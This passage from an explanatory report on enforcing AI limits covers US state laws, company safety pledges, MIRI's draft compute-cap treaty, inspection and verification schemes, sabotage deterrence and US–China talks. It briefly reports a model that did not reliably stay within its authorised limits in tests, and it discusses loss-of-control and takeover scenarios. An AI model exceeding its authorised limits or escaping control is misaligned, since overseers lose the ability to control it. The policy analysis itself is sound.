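A $1 million penalty would be only one six-hundredth of the $600 million gain in the example. These laws probably rely more on publicity than on penalties. Once a company has published its safety framework, employees, journalists and customers can compare what it does with what it promised. OSHA's press releases worked in a similar way, but they relied on inspectors' findings. The laws' future is uncertain, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

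In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stronger federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to take part in a government testing programme before deploying advanced systems, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. At that minimum rate, six months of violation would cost about $180 million, far less than the example's $600 million gain. But a daily penalty gives a company that is already breaking the rule a reason to stop.

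The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The agency can act against deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a company that misled customers about its safety measures. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, but it can obtain an order against the company and then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

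On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| | Size | Duration | Authority | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Small staff | Permanent | Strong, but disputed before release | Information requests by early December 2026 |
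| California law | Existing state offices | Permanent, but open to federal challenge | Small fines | Unproven |
| New York law | New office | From 2027, open to federal challenge | Small fines | Not yet in force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | New federal programme | None unless it passes | Strong | None |
| FTC inquiry | Large agency with many other duties | Length of the inquiry | Moderate | Inquiry under way by September 2026 |
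| White House accord | Company staff and auditors | As long as companies choose | None in law | Left to the companies |

The EU has the strongest authority in the table, but no arrangement yet combines strong authority with a large staff and a record of penalties.

### Companies that police themselves

Anthropic once pledged in its safety policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

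The change exposes a weakness of any promise that one company makes alone. When competitors are close behind, pausing hurts the company more and may do little for safety, because the others can carry on. But competition also tempts companies to release models too early, so the pledge no longer holds when it would be most useful. Because the company can rewrite its own policy, the policy barely ties its hands, in Fearon's terms.

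Companies sometimes halt work without being ordered to. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This went further than anything the EU had ordered by early December. But OpenAI acted after embarrassing incidents and while regulators were asking questions, so its decisions aren't clear evidence of what companies would do without any prospect of enforcement.

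In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Like the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, the evaluators could watch work as it happens instead of reading about it afterwards. They could also observe models before release, a stage at which the EU's authority is in doubt.

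How well evaluators deter violations will depend partly on who chooses and pays them. If the developer does both, evaluators will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the evaluators. But Christoph warns that few people are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, so the body would have few candidates, many of whom may have worked for the companies they would inspect.

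Someone also has to be able to act on what the evaluators find. A developer can ignore findings that are reported only to it. Publishing them can damage its reputation, although a confidentiality agreement might prevent publication. A report to the AI Office could lead to an order or a fine. If OpenAI or Anthropic offered to admit evaluators as a commitment in an EU case, the Commission could make the commitment legally binding, and the company could no longer drop it by rewriting its own policy.

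## Proposals for enforcing AI limits between states

The European Commission can take a company's model off the EU market, but no authority has comparable power over the United States or China. If either country broke an agreement to limit AI, it could veto any sanctions proposed in the UN Security Council. The two would have to enforce the agreement against each other while competing.

A government could also gain far more by cheating than a company gains from an early release. Proposals for international limits mostly aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every mental task. A government that secretly built such an AI might be able to disable its rivals' networks and weapons, and would then have little reason to fear sanctions. If it lost control of the AI, no penalty could undo the harm. A fine imposed on an exporter of chip machinery five years after the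 offence can still deter other exporters, but a state that breaks an AI agreement may be beyond punishment by then. Its rivals therefore need to find the project early and stop it, which makes denial more important than punishment.

### Finding a secret project in time

Suppose inspectors, satellites and informants together have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project. The chance that they miss it for six months in a row is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent, so the chance that they discover it in that time is 47 percent. Over twelve months, the chance of discovery rises to 72 percent.

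Other states also need time to act. If they take three months to agree on a response and carry it out, they have to discover a six-month project in its first three months.

| | Six-month project | Twelve-month project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a month, found before it finishes | 47% | 72% |
| 10% a month, found at least three months before it finishes | 27% | 61% |
| 20% a month, found at least three months before it finishes | 49% | 87% |

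Suppose the government values finishing the project at 100 and would lose 50 if stopped. With a 10 percent monthly chance of detection, it would gain about 8 on average from a twelve-month project, so it goes ahead. At 20 percent, it would lose about 30 on average from the same project but still gain about 27 from a six-month one. Better detection may therefore not be enough unless the agreement also makes cheating slower.

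Nobody knows the real monthly chance of detection, and applying one average to every project overstates how many inspectors would find if some are harder to detect than others. If half of all projects are hidden too well to be found and the rest face a 20 percent chance each month, the average at the start is still 10 percent. But inspectors would find only 47 percent of twelve-month projects before they finished, compared with 72 percent if every project faced a 10 percent chance each month.

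### A cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop governments and companies from building it, possibly for decades.

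The draft bans new training runs that use more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. Runs that use between 1 and 100 percent of the limit need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no approval.

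Within 120 days, governments would also have to put every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in declared facilities open to inspectors. After that, they would have to update their list of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

The limit on clusters makes cheating slower. Scher and colleagues put an H100's speed at 990 trillion operations a second. If chips achieve half of that in practice, the time a hidden cluster needs to reach the training limit, and the chance of discovering it meanwhile at 10 percent a month, are:

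| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 99% |
| 160 | 5 months | 40% |
| 1,600 | 15 days | 5% |

The last row probably understates the risk of discovery, because a large cluster uses more electricity and needs more staff. MIRI also set the limit below the level it considers dangerous, so a model trained just above it would be unlikely to threaten anyone. A run 100 times larger would take 1,600 chips four years. But the median estimate is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. A government that could hide a tenth of that number would finish the larger run in under six months. The draft therefore requires governments to track down existing chips as well as new ones.

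The limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in under two months what used to take them four years. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and faster AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in risky organisations.

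This research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce. The leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, so intelligence agencies could watch many of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers could easily escape notice.

### Who would judge and punish a breach

Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would run the system day to day, under an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. The body's head could tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft treats any unapproved run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers wouldn't have to prove what the developer intended. This makes it harder to cheat in small steps, which Schelling called salami tactics.

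The council approves challenge inspections, and its decisions need the agreement of all its members. Under that wording, China or the United States could block an inspection of its own suspicious site. This veto would do less damage than one in the Security Council, because each country would keep its own spies and satellites and would already have inspectors in the other's declared facilities. A refusal would also make the other side more suspicious.

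The draft relies on a dispute process after a breach, then on diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, states could take steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, and might destroy chips. States would carry out all of these measures because the technical body has no forces of its own.

Those threats would be credible against a small country that depends on American or Chinese trade. Scher and colleagues think a US–Chinese halt needs such threats, because another country would otherwise catch up, probably within a couple of years. The threats are weaker between the United States and China themselves. Each could badly hurt the other's economy, but only by hurting its own, and both have nuclear weapons.

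Moving chips into fewer places makes them easier to watch and destroy, which MIRI's team considers an advantage. But a government that fears losing all its chips in one attack has a reason to hide some. Destroying most of the world's AI chips in advance would give enforcers much more time, since a violator might need a decade to rebuild the industry. MIRI's team rejected this option because it would also end the chips' useful work.

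The paper concedes that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. It proposes building up to one in stages, starting with measures that make each side's AI work more visible to the other.

### Inspections that no state has to request

No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because an accusation can harm the state that makes it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a way to start AI inspections without an accusation. A new organisation would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data that companies volunteer. An anomaly, such as a warehouse that suddenly draws as much power as a data centre, would automatically trigger an inspection. Inspectors would also visit the most important sites routinely, and states could still request inspections.

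An automatic trigger keeps inspectors from relaxing once violations become rare, as does a law that fixes the number of visits. It also helps weak states, which could avoid accusing a powerful one.

The organisation would have to set its triggers carefully, a task that Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later work. Suppose one of 1,000 sites is cheating, and an alarm detects the cheat 95 percent of the time but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest sites. There would be about ten false alarms for each real one, so a flagged site would have only a 9 percent chance of being the cheat. That would justify a visit, but imposing sanctions or attacking a data centre on that basis would be reckless.

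Automatic triggers also don't settle how states will respond to a breach. The International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach without anyone having to request a challenge inspection, but the Security Council's members still disagreed about the response. The Uppsala proposal covers monitoring and inspection in some detail but leaves penalties to the governments that would write the treaty.

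Staffing could also be a problem. The Uppsala paper reports that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that keeps losing its best people to the companies it inspects might last for decades and still lack the expertise to detect their violations. AI inspectors would also have to rewrite their procedures often, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still largely use rules from 1997.

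### How ready the tools are

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses which agreements governments could check. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread one training run over many small data centres, and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work.

| What states agree to do | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
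|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The main difficulty is that a government has to show what its chips are doing without revealing military plans or a company's model. Harack and colleagues suggest installing simple monitoring hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. This separate centre could test whether the recorded work matches what a government declared, without showing either side the contents.

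MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification describes a similar method, in which inspectors repeat a sample of the recorded work on trusted machines. If 1 percent of a data centre's jobs belong to a banned training run, repeating 50 random jobs gives a 39 percent chance of including at least one of them, and repeating 300 gives a 95 percent chance. The method can't detect work on chips the inspectors don't know about, so they have to find those chips first.

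Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Chips that report their own location are less reliable. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and fake its position. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors in the data centres or switching the chips off.

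MIRI's researchers thought in 2025 that their proposed treaty would work with existing technology, but according to the Oxford report, governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres. The two groups probably differ mainly in how much intrusion they expect governments to accept. A government that lets foreign inspectors live at its data centres doesn't need monitoring hardware that protects its secrets, but few governments would let inspectors live at a military one.

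The Oxford authors treat how certain a verifier must be as a political choice, and they link the design of verification to how states will enforce the rule. In the detection example, states that need six months to respond have to accept weaker evidence than states that need one month, because if they waited to be sure, a short project would be finished before they could respond.

### Threatening sabotage

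In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, described a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could escalate to bombing data centres. Each state uses its own intelligence services to monitor its rivals and decides for itself when to act.

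Sabotage avoids the problem of vetoes and relies on denial rather than punishment. The United States and China both have the cyber capability to attempt it. But a cyberattack may cause only a short delay if engineers can restart from a saved copy of the model, so the saboteur needs to be able to regain access repeatedly.

One objection is that nobody knows where the red line is. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, and no single step may seem worth fighting over. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that governments should tell each other in advance which actions would bring which response. They most want to prevent AI from taking over AI research and rapidly improving itself. That is a clearer line than "dominance", though AI could still take over the research gradually.

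Critics also doubt that states could find or destroy a hidden project. The authors reply that the most advanced AI needs enormous data centres and many employees, which makes it hard to hide from spies. This is reasonable for now, but if developers can spread training over many small sites, as the Oxford report assumes they will, a saboteur would have to find and hit far more targets.

The most serious objection is that an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states build data centres away from cities and try the least violent methods first. They also propose inspections to reassure rivals, so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to make the practice predictable.

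Covert sabotage may be the most credible threat, because it carries less risk of war, but secrecy weakens it as a deterrent. If a training run fails and the engineers blame a software fault, their government learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Open attacks show resolve more clearly but are more dangerous. They can also end cooperation, as when Iran kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites.

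A threat of sabotage also needs an assurance that a state that holds back will be left alone. Without a treaty, there is no agreed definition of holding back, so a government may expect attacks however cautious it is. MIRI's draft treaty also allows force as a last resort, but it first sets numerical limits and a way to settle disputes. Its red lines are therefore much clearer, if governments can agree to them.

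### Where US and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the next round was due in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

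A warning channel could prevent an accidental war, although it does not limit what either country may build. For example, if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. The United States still leaves most such reporting rules to its states.

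When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they went a little further. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither has explained how anyone would check compliance.

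This promise has no inspectors, judge or penalty, and it concerns weapons, where the Oxford report found verification hardest. Both governments may keep it anyway, because neither wants a machine to start a war. If they do, that will be weak evidence that they would keep an agreement that required them to give up an advantage.

The prospects for such an agreement look poor for now. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, while China wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The two countries are also fighting over the chips that a treaty would have to count. Days before the meeting, Washington tightened its export controls and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option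 to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire, a former White House national security official, told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.
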